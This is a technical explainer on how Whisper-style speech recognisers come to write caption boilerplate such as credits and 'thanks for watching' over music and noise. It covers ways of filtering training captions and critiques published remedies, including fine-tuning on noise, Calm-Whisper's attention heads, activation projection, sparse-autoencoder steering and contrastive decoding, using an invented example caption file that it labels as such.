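Developers who still have their training captions can look for the source of invented text before training. They start with text searches because these take little effort. They count bracketed text, music symbols and repeated lines, then find phrases that recur across unrelated videos. Next, they compare the captions with an automatic transcript, listen to a sample, and decide what to do with each kind of text.

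The table below applies three of these checks to an invented caption file for a ninety-second video about mending a bicycle tyre. Ruth, the presenter, sings while she works. A dash means the check correctly leaves the line alone.

| Line | Start | Caption | Audio | Brackets and symbols | Recurring phrases | Machine transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | [Music] | Theme tune | Found | Found | Found |
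| 2 | 0:05 | Hi, I'm Ruth, and this is a flat tyre. | Speech | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0:10 | Take the wheel off first. | Speech | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0:14 | upbeat music | Instrumental music | Missed | Found | Found |
| 5 | 0:25 | Now pull out the old tube. | Speech | – | – | – |
| 6 | 0:32 | ♪ Daisy, Daisy ♪ | Ruth singing | Flagged, though she sings it | – | Flagged if the recogniser skips singing |
| 7 | 0:37 | give me your answer, do | Ruth singing | – | – | Flagged if the recogniser skips singing |
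| 8 | 0:50 | Pump it up and you're done. | Speech | – | – | – |
| 9 | 1:03 | Thanks for watching! | Theme tune | Missed | Found | Found, unless the recogniser invents it too |
| 10 | 1:20 | Subtitles by Anna | Theme tune | Missed | Found if the search ignores the name | Found |

### Brackets, symbols and repeated lines

The count should use the captions as downloaded. A script that deletes bracket characters but not the words between them turns "[upbeat music]" into "upbeat music", which a search for brackets will miss. That may be how line 4 lost its brackets.

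The search should cover round and square brackets, the full-width brackets in Japanese and Chinese captions, musical notes, hash marks and asterisks. Long labels can open on one line and close on the next, so it helps to join neighbouring lines before searching. Counting files as well as labels shows whether 50,000 [Music] labels come from 50,000 videos or from a few channels that label every change of tune.

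Someone should then read the most common bracketed strings. Some will be speaker names, and others labels for a foreign language or asides the speaker actually said. In Ruth's file, the search finds lines 1 and 6. Deleting all of line 6 would remove words she sings, but deleting only the notes would keep them.

A program can find repeated lines by comparing each line with the one before it. Repeats are common in machine-made captions, partly because some formats show a line again as the text scrolls. Ruth's file has no repeats. But a careful captioner may write [Music] twice in a row, and a rule that drops any file with a repeat would then discard all the speech in that file. Removing labels before checking for repeats prevents this.

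### Phrases that recur across videos

A symbol search misses credits and sign-offs because they contain ordinary words. But the same lines recur across channels, so a developer can find them by counting how many different channels use each line. Counting videos would be misleading, because "Hi, I'm Ruth" might open 300 videos on one channel and be spoken in all of them.

The names in credits also vary, but grouping lines by their first two or three words puts "Subtitles by Anna" with other credits that start the same way. Counting the last caption in each file separately will bring credits to the top of the list.

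Public lists of phrases that Whisper has invented can provide search terms. Zolkepli merged four of them, including the tally by Barański and colleagues and NVIDIA's list of 3,028 phrases in 23 languages, which it uses to filter machine-made transcripts. The merged list needs cleaning before use. Of the 39,476 entries he considered turning into synthetic speech, 35,594 had appeared only once, and many of those were sentence fragments, such as one about a vehicle's mileage. The other 3,882 had a median length of two words.

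These short phrases are often things people say, so a match is only a reason to check the audio. Deleting every "thanks for watching" would also remove the examples in which someone says it. The lists consist mostly of phrases Whisper outputs, so they may also miss boilerplate from another collection, such as a local broadcaster's credit.

### Comparing captions with a machine transcript

The next check calculates the WER between a speech recogniser's transcript and the captions, treating the captions as the correct text. Suppose the recogniser gets all of Ruth's speech and singing right and writes nothing for the music.

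| Part of the video | Caption words | Words without a match | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| 0:30–1:00 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1:00–1:30 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Whole file | 42 | 9 | 21% |

*OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of comparison to prepare web captions for training open English models built like Whisper. It dropped a transcript if its WER was above 0.5, and a segment if its WER was above 0.7. Under those rules, Ruth's file would lose only its last segment. "[Music]" and "upbeat music" would remain in the training target for the first segment because most of the words around them are correct.

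A stricter limit would catch both labels but also discard real speech. *GigaSpeech* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2021) capped the WER at 4% for a 10,000-hour training set of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube recordings, and at 0% for its smaller subsets. A 4% cap would also remove Ruth's first segment, including 20 correctly captioned words.

Comparing line by line avoids this loss. Nothing in the machine transcript matches line 4, so the developer can delete "upbeat music" and keep the speech on either side. The comparison requires a recogniser that timestamps each word, and a margin of a second or two for captions that appear early or late.

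The recogniser also must not make the same mistake as the captions. Whisper might write "thanks for watching" over Ruth's closing music, which would match three of the six words in the last segment. The error rate would fall to 50%, and the segment would stay in the training data with both unspoken lines. YouTube's automatic captions are a poor choice for finding music labels because they contain [Music] themselves. *Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* compared captions with transcripts from both Whisper large-v3 and VoxRex, a Swedish recogniser of a different design, to guard against text that Whisper invents.

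A mismatch can also come from a recogniser error. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (Matsuura and Mimura, 2026) gives a Japanese example in which the caption correctly had "using lightly grilled sardine" but the recogniser output "starting" as the last word. The character error rate (CER), which counts characters instead of words, was 11.5%. In another example, the caption began with words spoken just before the clip, and the CER was 25%. A limit of 10% would reject both captions, although only the second was wrong.

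Condensed subtitles also cause false alarms. The Swedish team's looser filter kept 18,468 hours from the broadcaster SVT, while its stricter filter kept 688, about 4% as much. For YouTube, the looser filter kept 7,164 hours and the stricter one kept 2,001, about 28% as much. The team notes that Swedish television subtitles tend to shorten what people say, while YouTube captions are generally closer to the spoken words. Much of what the stricter filter removed was therefore probably ordinary subtitles without sound labels.

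### Listening to a sample

A person needs to check the results by ear, using a sample of the text that each filter removed and a separate sample of the text that all of them kept. These show how much spoken text the filters would delete and what unspoken text they miss. The sample of kept text should include plenty of segments from the ends of videos, where unspoken lines are most common. Playing a few seconds on either side of each caption helps the listener tell a late caption from one that nobody spoke.

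Segments that are about to get an empty transcript need to be sampled separately and checked, because any speech in them will teach the model to skip speech. Suppose the developer plans to give 100,000 segments empty transcripts, listens to 300 chosen at random and hears speech in six. That is 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.9% to 4.3%, so about 900 to 4,300 of the segments would train the model to ignore speech. Running a voice activity detector over all 100,000 and removing any that might contain speech would lower that number, but it would also remove some genuine silence.

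### What to do with each kind of text

Deletion is the right choice for most kinds of unspoken text, but it can do harm if the audio contains speech that the caption describes or replaces.

| Kind of text | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sound label between lines of speech | Delete it, or replace it with a tag | Keep |
| Label attached to speech, such as "Thank you. (Applause)" | Delete only the label | Keep |
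| Speaker name | Delete the name and keep the words | Keep |
| Subtitle credit | Delete | Keep, after checking for speech |
| "Thanks for watching" | Keep it if someone says it, otherwise delete it | Keep |
| Lyrics | Follow one rule for the whole collection | Keep, or drop segments of singing |
| Language note, such as "[speaking Spanish]" | Replace it with the words spoken | Drop if nobody can supply the words |
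| Repeated line caused by the file format | Keep one copy | Keep |

Language notes such as "[speaking Spanish]" are the most dangerous to delete automatically. If a script removes the note and leaves the target empty, the model trains on Spanish speech with an empty transcript as the correct answer. Dropping the audio along with the note is safer.

Captioners handle lyrics differently, so the training data needs one consistent rule. If half the songs have lyrics and the rest have only [Music], the model gets contradictory examples for similar singing. A developer who doesn't want lyrics in transcripts could give singing an empty target, but that might also make the model skip chanting or speech over loud music. Dropping segments of singing avoids that risk, but leaves the model with no examples of how to handle songs.

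After these changes, the developer should rebuild the training segments and their timestamps. Ruth's first segment would have three lines of speech with music between them and no text for the music, which makes it a useful training example. Her last segment would have no words.

### Segments left without words

A developer can drop a wordless segment, keep it with an empty target, or give it a fixed tag that means music or noise. Dropping it is simplest and often happens by accident, since many data pipelines discard any clip without text, but the model then loses an example of when to write nothing.

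Of the 1,000 segments of closing music in the earlier example, 600 had no caption and 400 had text that nobody spoke. Suppose a good filter finds 380 of the 400 and misses 20.

| Treatment of wordless segments | Segments left | With unspoken text | Empty | Tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep them with an empty target | 1,000 | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Give them all a music tag | 1,000 | 2% | 0% | 98% |

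The filter found 95% of the unspoken text in every row, but if the developer drops the cleaned segments, all the closing music left in the data comes with text. A model that fitted those 20 segments perfectly would write text for closing music every time. In practice, 20 segments influence training much less than 400 would, and the model may learn something from wordless gaps inside other segments. Still, it would have no example of a whole segment of closing music with a correct transcript.

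Removing the text from these segments makes no text by far the most probable output. For a model with Whisper's format, at least some of the emptied segments should have a language token followed directly by the end marker. Some "empty" segments may contain speech with missing captions, so they need a separate check.

Tagging music in the captions teaches the model to label it, so the model can pass that information to a later program. GigaSpeech, for example, has separate tags for music and noise. The tag should be a single token that never stands for a spoken word, so that software can remove it without also deleting the spoken word "music". In a translation model, the tag should be the same for every language, or the model will translate it.

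Tags also have to be consistent. If the developer tags only the segments captioned [Music], similar music will be tagged in some examples and not in others, and the model would reproduce the captioners' inconsistency. Consistent tagging needs a sound classifier or human listeners, so it takes more work than emptying the target. For a product that only needs a transcript, an empty target is the better choice.

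### Results from two large collections

Ngo and colleagues measured how filtering affected speech recognition. They began with 3 million hours of English audio and 17 million transcripts. Cutting the recordings into segments left 2.4 million hours, and requiring both the audio and the text to be in English reduced this to 2.01 million. The final dataset had about 1 million hours.

They then trained their smallest model, with 39 million parameters, on versions of the data filtered in different ways. The table gives the average WER over 14 collections of short speech recordings. Each row after the first is a separate test against the same 37.2% baseline.

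| Filter added to the language check | Hours left | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,010,447 | 37.2% |
| Remove transcripts mostly in capitals or lower case | 1,367,506 | 32.4% |
| Remove transcripts with repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 22.7% |
| Remove repeated lines and capitals | 1,139,722 | 21.9% |
| Remove repeated lines, capitals and lower case | 944,106 | 22.6% |
| Compare with machine transcripts | 908,923 | 20.7% |

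Removing transcripts with repeated lines cut the WER by 14.5 percentage points, and finding them only requires comparing neighbouring lines. Ngo and colleagues say that repeats can misalign the text with the audio. Training on repeats might also have made the model loop, which adds wrong words, but they don't report loops separately. Filtering by comparison with machine transcripts cut the WER slightly more but removed about 300,000 more hours. For the final collection, they combined this comparison with the filters for repeated lines and capitals.

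Losing data seems to matter little at this scale. In another test, the team trained a 74-million-parameter model on different fractions of the final collection for the same total time. Going from about 50,000 hours to the full million hours lowered the WER on short recordings by only 2.1 points. A developer with this much audio can discard doubtful captions without much harm, although larger models might benefit more from the extra hours.

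None of this shows whether the models produce text when nobody is speaking. Ai2, the institute that released them, says the 21 test sets include audiobooks, calls, meetings and lectures. All of them contain speech, and the paper doesn't report what the models output for music, noise or silence. It also doesn't describe a filter for bracketed labels. A file with accurate speech and a few [Music] labels could pass every step, as Ruth's would. The duplicate check wouldn't catch credits either, because it looked for transcripts that were about 75% alike, and two different videos with the same credit aren't that similar.

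The filters probably also removed many wordless segments. Captioned music would usually fail the comparison with a machine transcript, and the language check would drop it if the detector labelled it as anything but English. Outsiders can test this because Ai2 has released the models, the filtering code and the identifiers of the recordings. They could count the labels left after each step, then train the smallest model with the wordless segments dropped, emptied or tagged, and run all three versions on the same non-speech clips.

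Matsuura and Mimura filtered about 90,000 hours of Japanese web audio, divided into 72 million samples. They first removed parentheses and unpronounced symbols, but they do not report whether they also deleted the text inside the parentheses. If they didn't, a label such as "(applause)" would have become an ordinary word.

They trained a CTC model on the whole collection and used it to transcribe the same recordings. They argue that this could work because most captions match the speech and the model is too small to memorise millions of unrelated errors. A quarter of the samples had a CER of 2.9% or less. More than 3 million, about 4%, had a CER of 100% or more, so their captions had little or nothing in common with the model's transcripts. The paper doesn't sort these by cause, so they could include music labels, credits, badly timed captions and speech the model couldn't recognise.

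The argument is weaker for caption boilerplate. Unlike random errors, credits recur, so a model can learn a common one from thousands of similar endings. It would then write the same credit, and the sample would get a low CER. A CTC model may be less prone to this than one with a decoder, but the developer should still search for recurring phrases before relying on the comparison.

Matsuura and Mimura next trained the model for another 100,000 steps on samples below different CER limits. Limits between 20% and 40% worked best and reduced the CER on speech tests by up to 6.4% in relative terms. Limits of 10% or less kept the cleanest captions but helped little, probably because they also removed difficult speech that had correct captions.

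They then selected training samples that sounded like the intended use. A separate speech model turned each recording into a list of numbers, and the program picked the 500,000 samples closest to the average for the target recordings. The test used monologues recorded in cafés, in museums and by roads. Further training on the selected samples gave a character error rate (CER) of 35.3%, compared with 36.7% for a random selection from the same filtered data, a relative reduction of 4.0%. Filtering and selection together lowered the CER from 38.8% to 35.3%.

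These tests also used only speech. Selection could make invented text more likely, because samples chosen to resemble someone talking in a café will rarely include closing music. A developer using this method should add checked non-speech audio after the selection.

### Training with non-speech audio from the start

The Swedish team had to add its 100 hours of non-speech audio separately, because its filters would have removed every example without speech. Those hours were about 0.2% of the 56,514 hours in the first training stage. The finished models did much better than OpenAI's on three Swedish speech tests, but the team did not test them on non-speech audio, so it is unclear whether 100 hours was enough.

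A clearer test comes from NVIDIA's Canary, a model for recognition and translation in English, German, Spanish and French. Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, added 300 hours of noise, music and other non-speech audio from AudioSet and treated it as a fifth language when choosing training examples. They set the probability of choosing each language in proportion to the square root of its share of the hours:

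probability of language s = √(hours in s ÷ total hours) ÷ sum of the same square root for every language

Non-speech audio made up about 0.4% of the 81,500 hours of recognition data. Within the recognition data alone, the formula raises its share of training examples to about 3.5%. Because the formula uses square roots, it gives small groups a larger share, so the team could train the model on silence and noise often without collecting thousands of hours of them. The team used the non-speech clips only in the second training stage, which covered 75,000 of the 225,000 updates. Puvvada and colleagues say this was for convenience and that the method doesn't require two stages.

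They ran the models on 48 hours of music and noise from MUSAN, a public sound collection, and counted the characters written per minute.

| Model | Invented characters per minute |
|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 114.8 |
| Canary without the non-speech training | 95.61 |
| Canary with it | 70.75 |

The added audio reduced Canary's invented text by 26%. This is useful evidence because the two Canary versions share a design and most of their training data, whereas Whisper differs from both in many ways. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the version without non-speech audio also went through the second stage. If it didn't, some of the improvement could come from longer training.

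Canary still wrote 70.75 characters per minute, equivalent to writing "Thank you" almost eight times a minute. Some of the MUSAN recordings contain singing, so part of the output may be lyrics. But Canary-1B also wrote text for most of the non-speech clips that Borodin and colleagues used. The character count doesn't show whether the extra training made Canary write nothing for more clips or only made its invented text shorter.

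Puvvada and colleagues report no WER for a version of Canary trained without the non-speech audio, so it is unclear whether that audio makes Canary miss more speech. It might, since Zolkepli found that fine-tuning Whisper mostly on empty targets made it miss spoken phrases. The risk should be lower for Canary because non-speech audio made up a much smaller share of its training examples, alongside tens of thousands of hours of speech.

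*Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a later model, Canary-1B-v2, on 1.7 million hours of audio in 25 European languages. Part of the data came from Granary, a dataset whose makers filter out invented text. The team also added non-speech audio to reduce hallucinations in both transcription and translation.

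## Changing a model that is already trained

Outsiders who can't retrain Whisper on cleaner captions can still fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further, or change its calculations while it runs. The simplest remedy is to fine-tune it on recordings of noise with empty transcripts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole decoder of Whisper large-v3 this way for three epochs, or passes through the training data. The hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K fell from 99.97% to 0.01%, which is one clip in 8,732. But the word error rate on LibriSpeech, which contains English audiobook recordings, rose from 2.12% to 100%.

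An empty transcript has a WER of exactly 100%, because every spoken word counts as a deletion. The model had almost certainly stopped writing any text for speech or noise.

### Why training on noise alone silences a model

Before the first word, the decoder gives some probability to the end marker, which would leave the transcript empty. A simplified formula for that probability is

P(stop | audio) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + f(audio)))

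where b is the same for every recording and f depends on the sound. A real decoder has no single parameter b, but many of its parameters together can have the same effect. If the correct transcript is empty, the loss is −log P(stop | audio), and raising b lowers it for every clip. Training could instead change f so that noise scores higher than speech, but a dataset without speech gives it no reason to.

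Suppose b + f(audio) starts at −2 for noise and −5 for speech, so the probability of stopping is 12% for noise and 0.7% for speech. If fine-tuning raises b by 7, the probabilities become 99.3% and 88%. The loss on noise falls from 2.13 to 0.007, but the model now returns nothing for most speech. Speech clips in the training data would have counteracted the increase in b, because their loss for stopping too early, −log(1 − P(stop | audio)), would have risen from 0.007 to 2.13.

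Raising b also does nothing to the wording. For audio in which nobody speaks,

P(phrase | audio) = P(model writes | audio) × P(phrase | model writes, audio)

If a model writes text for 90% of music clips, and half the time that text is "thanks for watching", the phrase appears for 45% of clips. One remedy might reduce the share of clips with text to 10%, so that the phrase appears for 5% but still makes up half of the outputs. Another might stop the model associating music with the phrase but leave it writing something else for 90% of clips. The hallucination rate measures only how often the model writes text, so a lower rate doesn't show that the association is gone. The model must still be able to write the phrase, since people do say it.

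### Adding speech that contains the invented phrases

Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper turbo that Mesolitica had fine-tuned on data including non-speech audio. The Malay model wrote words for 9.3% of everyday sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo model. But it returned nothing for 58.0% of clips of repeated speech. When synthetic speech contained phrases that models commonly invent, it recovered only 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

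Zolkepli concludes that the non-speech audio taught the model to write less in general. The Malay training could be part of the cause, because the model also did badly in most other languages.

His own experiment separates the two causes better. He fine-tuned 33 pairs of models, with each pair differing only in whether the training data included synthetic speech containing the commonly invented phrases. With that speech included, a model might train on closing music paired with an empty transcript and on a voice saying "thank you for watching" paired with those words. Adding the speech raised phrase recovery in 32 pairs and, less predictably, reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31. This may be because, in the formula above, raising b no longer lowers the loss on every example when the same phrase is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so training has to make the model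 attend to the sound.

Zolkepli's best model wrote words for one of the 42 room tone clips (2.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 12%), down from 61.9%. On real non-speech recordings selected for failures, the rate fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. Phrase recovery rose to 82.7%, but some of the gain may come from familiarity with the voices, because the training and test phrases came from the same synthetic collection.

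These results are the best evidence so far that fine-tuning can weaken the link between non-speech audio and caption phrases without stopping the model from transcribing speech. The evidence would be stronger with a count of each phrase that remained in the 47.8%.

### Calm-Whisper and its attention heads

Wang and colleagues kept speech out of their training data and instead limited which parts of the decoder could change. They worked with attention heads, which let the decoder use information from the tokens it already has. A head compares the current position with each available position, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and returns a weighted sum:

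output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the information from position i and wᵢ is its weight. Each decoder layer in large-v3 has 20 such self-attention heads running in parallel. Separate cross-attention heads bring in the audio.

To find out which heads contributed to invented text, Wang and colleagues masked them one at a time, removing each head's contribution, and tested the model on UrbanSound8K each time. Masking any one of eight heads lowered the hallucination rate. Masking head 1 lowered it most, by more than 30%, followed by heads 6 and 11. They report that masking any of the other 12 raised the rate, and they take this as a sign that those heads cope well with noise. But the unmasked model already produced text for all but about three clips, so the rate had almost no room to rise.

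The "three heads" are actually 96 of the decoder's 640 heads, because the later fine-tuning changed heads 1, 6 and 11 in each of large-v3's 32 layers. Heads with the same number in different layers have no built-in connection, so searching layer by layer might have found a smaller group.

The team then froze the rest of the model and fine-tuned these heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. The audio came from AudioSet, MUSAN and DEMAND, which has background noise from 18 environments. The last two columns in the table give the WER on LibriSpeech's clearer and harder test recordings.

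| Change to large-v3 | Hallucination rate | WER, clearer | WER, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Mask heads 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| Mask heads 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| Mask heads 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| Mask heads 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Mask heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Fine-tune the whole decoder, 3 epochs | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
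| Fine-tune heads 1, 6 and 11, 3 epochs | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Fine-tune heads 1, 6 and 11, 5 epochs | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |

Calm-Whisper, in the last row, invents text far less often than the original model and transcribes audiobooks almost as well. Masking the same heads instead harms speech transcription more, presumably because those heads also help transcribe speech.

The heads don't act independently. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left a higher hallucination rate than masking head 1 alone, and masking head 0 along with the other three raised the rate from 24.10% to 28.91%. So the claim that three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations describes the effect of masking those three together, not a fixed share for each head.

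Wang and colleagues compared training their three heads with training the whole decoder, but not with training three other heads, so the low WER could come from choosing the right heads or from changing so little of the model. The WER began to rise more steeply as training continued, and the team judged the balance best at five to six epochs. We would expect this when a model is trained without speech, because only the frozen parameters and an early stop protect its accuracy on speech. The team chose the heads and reported the result using the same dataset, UrbanSound8K, so the rate on unfamiliar sounds may be higher than 15.51%.

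It is unclear whether Calm-Whisper lost any caption text. Outputs longer than five tokens fell 88%, from 742 to 91, while outputs of all lengths fell 84%. These similar drops suggest that the model mainly became more likely to return nothing. But length is a crude measure, and Wang and colleagues list the common phrases only for the original model.

### Activation projection

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* changes the model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates as it processes a recording, during decoding and leaves its parameters unchanged. The method first runs the original model on 1,200 environmental recordings from ESC-50. The model returns text for some and nothing for the rest, and the method saves the decoder's activations at one layer for both groups. It then pairs clips from the two groups, subtracts one clip's activations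 from the other's in each pair, and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the pairs differ most.

While the model runs, the program removes those directions from its activations:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the list of activations, written as a row, and each row of B is one of the chosen directions. The product hBᵀ measures how far h extends along each direction, and multiplying by B turns those measurements back into activations that the program can subtract. The strength α is 1 for complete removal. With two activations, h = (2, 1), and one direction, B = (0.6, 0.8), the measurement is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along B.

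For large-v3, the method removes four directions at decoder layer 28. It can do this for every recording or only for those selected by a gate. With the gate, Whisper first decodes normally, then decodes again with the directions removed only if the no-speech probability from the first pass was at least 0.05. In both cases, Whisper discards the text if the final no-speech probability is above 0.6. The WER and false rejection rate below are for LibriSpeech's clearer recordings.

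| Model | Projection | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K | FSD50K | WER | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 23.50% | 12.33% | 21.35% | 4.04% | 0.00% |
| Small | Always | 1.50% | 0.81% | 6.68% | 4.51% | 0.64% |
| Small | Gated | 1.53% | 0.84% | 6.84% | 4.37% | 0.41% |
| Large-v3 | None | 44.25% | 76.08% | 21.35% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Large-v3 | Always | 1.50% | 0.87% | 0.18% | 12.95% | 10.50% |
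| Large-v3 | Gated | 8.38% | 2.74% | 1.15% | 6.17% | 2.86% |

The reported figure on FSD50K is 21.35% for both original models. If that is a copying error, the improvement for one of them is also wrong, and so is the reported average of 31.31% before projection. The ESC-50 results don't have this problem, and they come from 800 clips that weren't used to choose the directions.

On those clips, always applying the projection cuts large-v3's hallucination rate from 44.25% to 1.50%, but the model then discards about one speech recording in ten. With the gate, it discards only 2.86% of speech recordings, but the hallucination rate is 8.38%. The two settings differ only for clips with a first no-speech probability below 0.05, so at least 55 of the 800 clips must have scored below that, almost as low as speech.

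The projection works by raising the no-speech probability, and its effect on speech recordings is consistent with this. With the gate, large-v3 rejects 2.8 percentage points more of the speech recordings, and its WER rises by 2.1 points. When the projection is always on, the increases are 10.5 and 8.9 points. The rejected recordings could account for the whole rise in WER, with little change to the remaining transcripts. This suggests that the projection makes the model more likely to return no text. The paper reports no evidence that caption phrases became less likely when the model does output text.

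A lower no-speech threshold might achieve some of the same effect more simply. For Whisper medium without projection, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 cut the average hallucination rate from 42.75% to 13.08%, with 0.80% false rejection. With projection and the usual threshold, the hallucination rate was 5.09%, with 7.03% false rejection. Because the paper does not test thresholds below 0.4, we can't tell which method would reject less speech at the same hallucination rate.

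The choice of directions also needs a control. Subtracting a clip of rain from a clip of barking leaves the ordinary differences between the two sounds, as well as any difference connected with invented text. Removing four random directions, or the main directions of difference between any two groups of sounds, would show how much the selection matters.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to break a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper small and HuBERT. Whisper small's encoder describes each moment of audio with 768 numbers. The autoencoder converts these into 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. It learns to rebuild the original numbers from those features. Some features respond to recognisable sounds, such as laughter.

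To reduce hallucinations, the team trained a classifier to predict from the features which non-speech clips would get a no-speech probability below 0.5. They took the 100 features that most influenced the prediction, shifted each in the opposite direction and converted the result back into activations. On average across three collections, the share of non-speech clips that Whisper classified as speech fell from 37% to 11%, while the WER rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the shift brought the share close to zero but raised the WER to 98.4%.

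A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, also tested large-v3. The table shows the share of 26,963 non-speech clips that passed Whisper's own checks. It also shows error rates for English audiobooks and for Chinese recordings from FLEURS, a multilingual speech collection.

| Model | Encoder layer changed | Non-speech clips passed | English WER | Chinese CER |
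|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 72.63% | 3.50% | 21.96% |
| Small | 1 (first) | 0.89% | 123.95% | 750.76% |
| Small | 12 (last) | 14.11% | 4.45% | 79.01% |
| Large-v3 | None | 86.88% | 2.11% | 9.29% |
| Large-v3 | 32 (last) | 29.03% | 2.38% | 42.87% |
| Large-v3 | 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 59.92% |

Changing the last layer made the English transcripts modestly worse and the Chinese transcripts nearly useless. The autoencoders were probably not trained on Chinese speech. Even passing the small model's activations through an autoencoder without shifting any features raised the Chinese error rate to about 30%, averaged over layers. Anyone who wants to use this remedy for several languages would first need an autoencoder trained on them.

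The first-layer result has the lowest rate in the table, but the model wrote more wrong words for English speech than there were words to transcribe, so the rate alone can be misleading. Both papers also judge non-speech clips by Whisper's internal scores instead of counting the text it wrote. They choose features that predict those scores, shift the features, and report that the scores moved. This shows that the encoder has some influence over whether Whisper accepts a clip as speech, but not whether shifting the features changes how often it writes captions such as "thanks for watching".

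This method is hard to compare with Calm-Whisper for the same reason. The follow-up compares its 19.88% on UrbanSound8K with Calm-Whisper's 15.51%, but the Calm-Whisper paper counted every clip for which the model produced any text.

### Distillation from clean speech

Tripathi, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Listen Like a Teacher*, used distillation to make Whisper small more reliable in noise. A teacher model hears clean speech, and the student hears the same speech with noise added. Besides learning the correct transcript, the student learns to match the teacher's internal representations:

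loss = 0.8 × encoder difference + decoder difference + attention difference + transcript loss

The first two differences are measured with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. The third is the difference in where the two decoders attend in the audio. About 1% of the student's training data is noise without speech, paired with empty transcripts.

The original model's word error rate, averaged over clean English speech and five levels of noise, was 12.97%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the noisy data lowered it to 12.46%, and the full method, which also lets the decoder draw on several encoder layers, lowered it to 8.56%. So the method helps with noisy speech. Tripathi and colleagues call the improvement a reduction in hallucination, but they measured it only on recordings that contained speech.

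The matching terms don't discourage caption phrases over music. The empty transcripts might, but to find out, someone would have to train versions with and without that 1% and compare them on clips in which nobody speaks. Until then, the method is better described as a remedy for noisy speech than for invented captions.

### Contrastive decoding

Ahn, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper-CD*, took aim at the wording itself. For each possible next token, Whisper calculates a logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. Contrastive decoding calculates the logits once for the real audio and again for a deliberately spoiled version, then combines them:

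new logit = (1 + α) × logit from real audio − α × logit from spoiled audio

A token that scores well without useful audio drops relative to one whose score depends on the recording. Suppose that, over closing music, "Thanks" has a logit of 6 and the end marker has 5. When silence replaces the music, "Thanks" stays at 6 and the end marker falls to 3. If α is 1, the new logits are 6 for "Thanks" and 7 for the end marker, so the transcript stays empty.

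The same formula can make the error more likely. If silence gave the end marker a logit of 6, its new logit would be 4, and "Thanks" would lead it by more than before. If the recording is itself silent, the real and spoiled logits are the same, so the formula returns the original logit. Contrastive decoding is therefore unlikely to remove a credit that Whisper writes over complete silence.

Ahn and colleagues used three spoiled versions of each segment: one with added noise, one silent, and one shifted by seven seconds. On CORAAL, a collection of interviews, combining all three cut WER from 38.75% to 14.43% for Whisper turbo and from 208.76% to 45.77% for large-v3. Rates above 100% come from long loops. Ahn and colleagues made these loops more likely by giving the model its earlier text as context and turning off retries at higher temperatures.

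They also report that the context alone raised large-v3's WER on CORAAL by over 190 percentage points. By that figure, turning the context off would bring the WER below 19%, lower than contrastive decoding achieved with the context on. Contrastive decoding could still suit someone who needs the context. But the paper's examples show it breaking loops during speech, and the paper doesn't give a hallucination rate for non-speech clips.

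Research on image models gives another reason for caution. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tested contrastive decoding on models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. The method raised the scores of absent objects more often than it lowered them. Replacing the contrast with random numbers of similar size, which contained no information about the picture, gave slightly better results. Speech models may behave differently, but the same control would be easy to run on Whisper. If random changes reduced "thanks for watching" just as much, the spoiled audio would not be the reason for the improvement.

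### Testing whether the caption phrases remain

Projection, steering and contrastive decoding don't change the model's parameters, so Whisper keeps what it learned from captions, and turning these methods off brings back the old output. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, but it may only teach the model to stop before it writes a caption phrase.

To check whether a remedy has weakened the link between closing music and credits, a developer can force the model to write something. The developer runs the model on the same music before and after the remedy, with the no-speech check off and the end marker blocked at the first step, and compares the probabilities of a list of credits and sign-offs with those of ordinary sentences. If "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" is as likely as before, the remedy has only made the model more likely to return nothing. If the credits have become less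 likely and the ordinary sentences haven't, the link has weakened. The developer should repeat the test in several languages, since a remedy that works with the English token could fail to affect the German ZDF credit.

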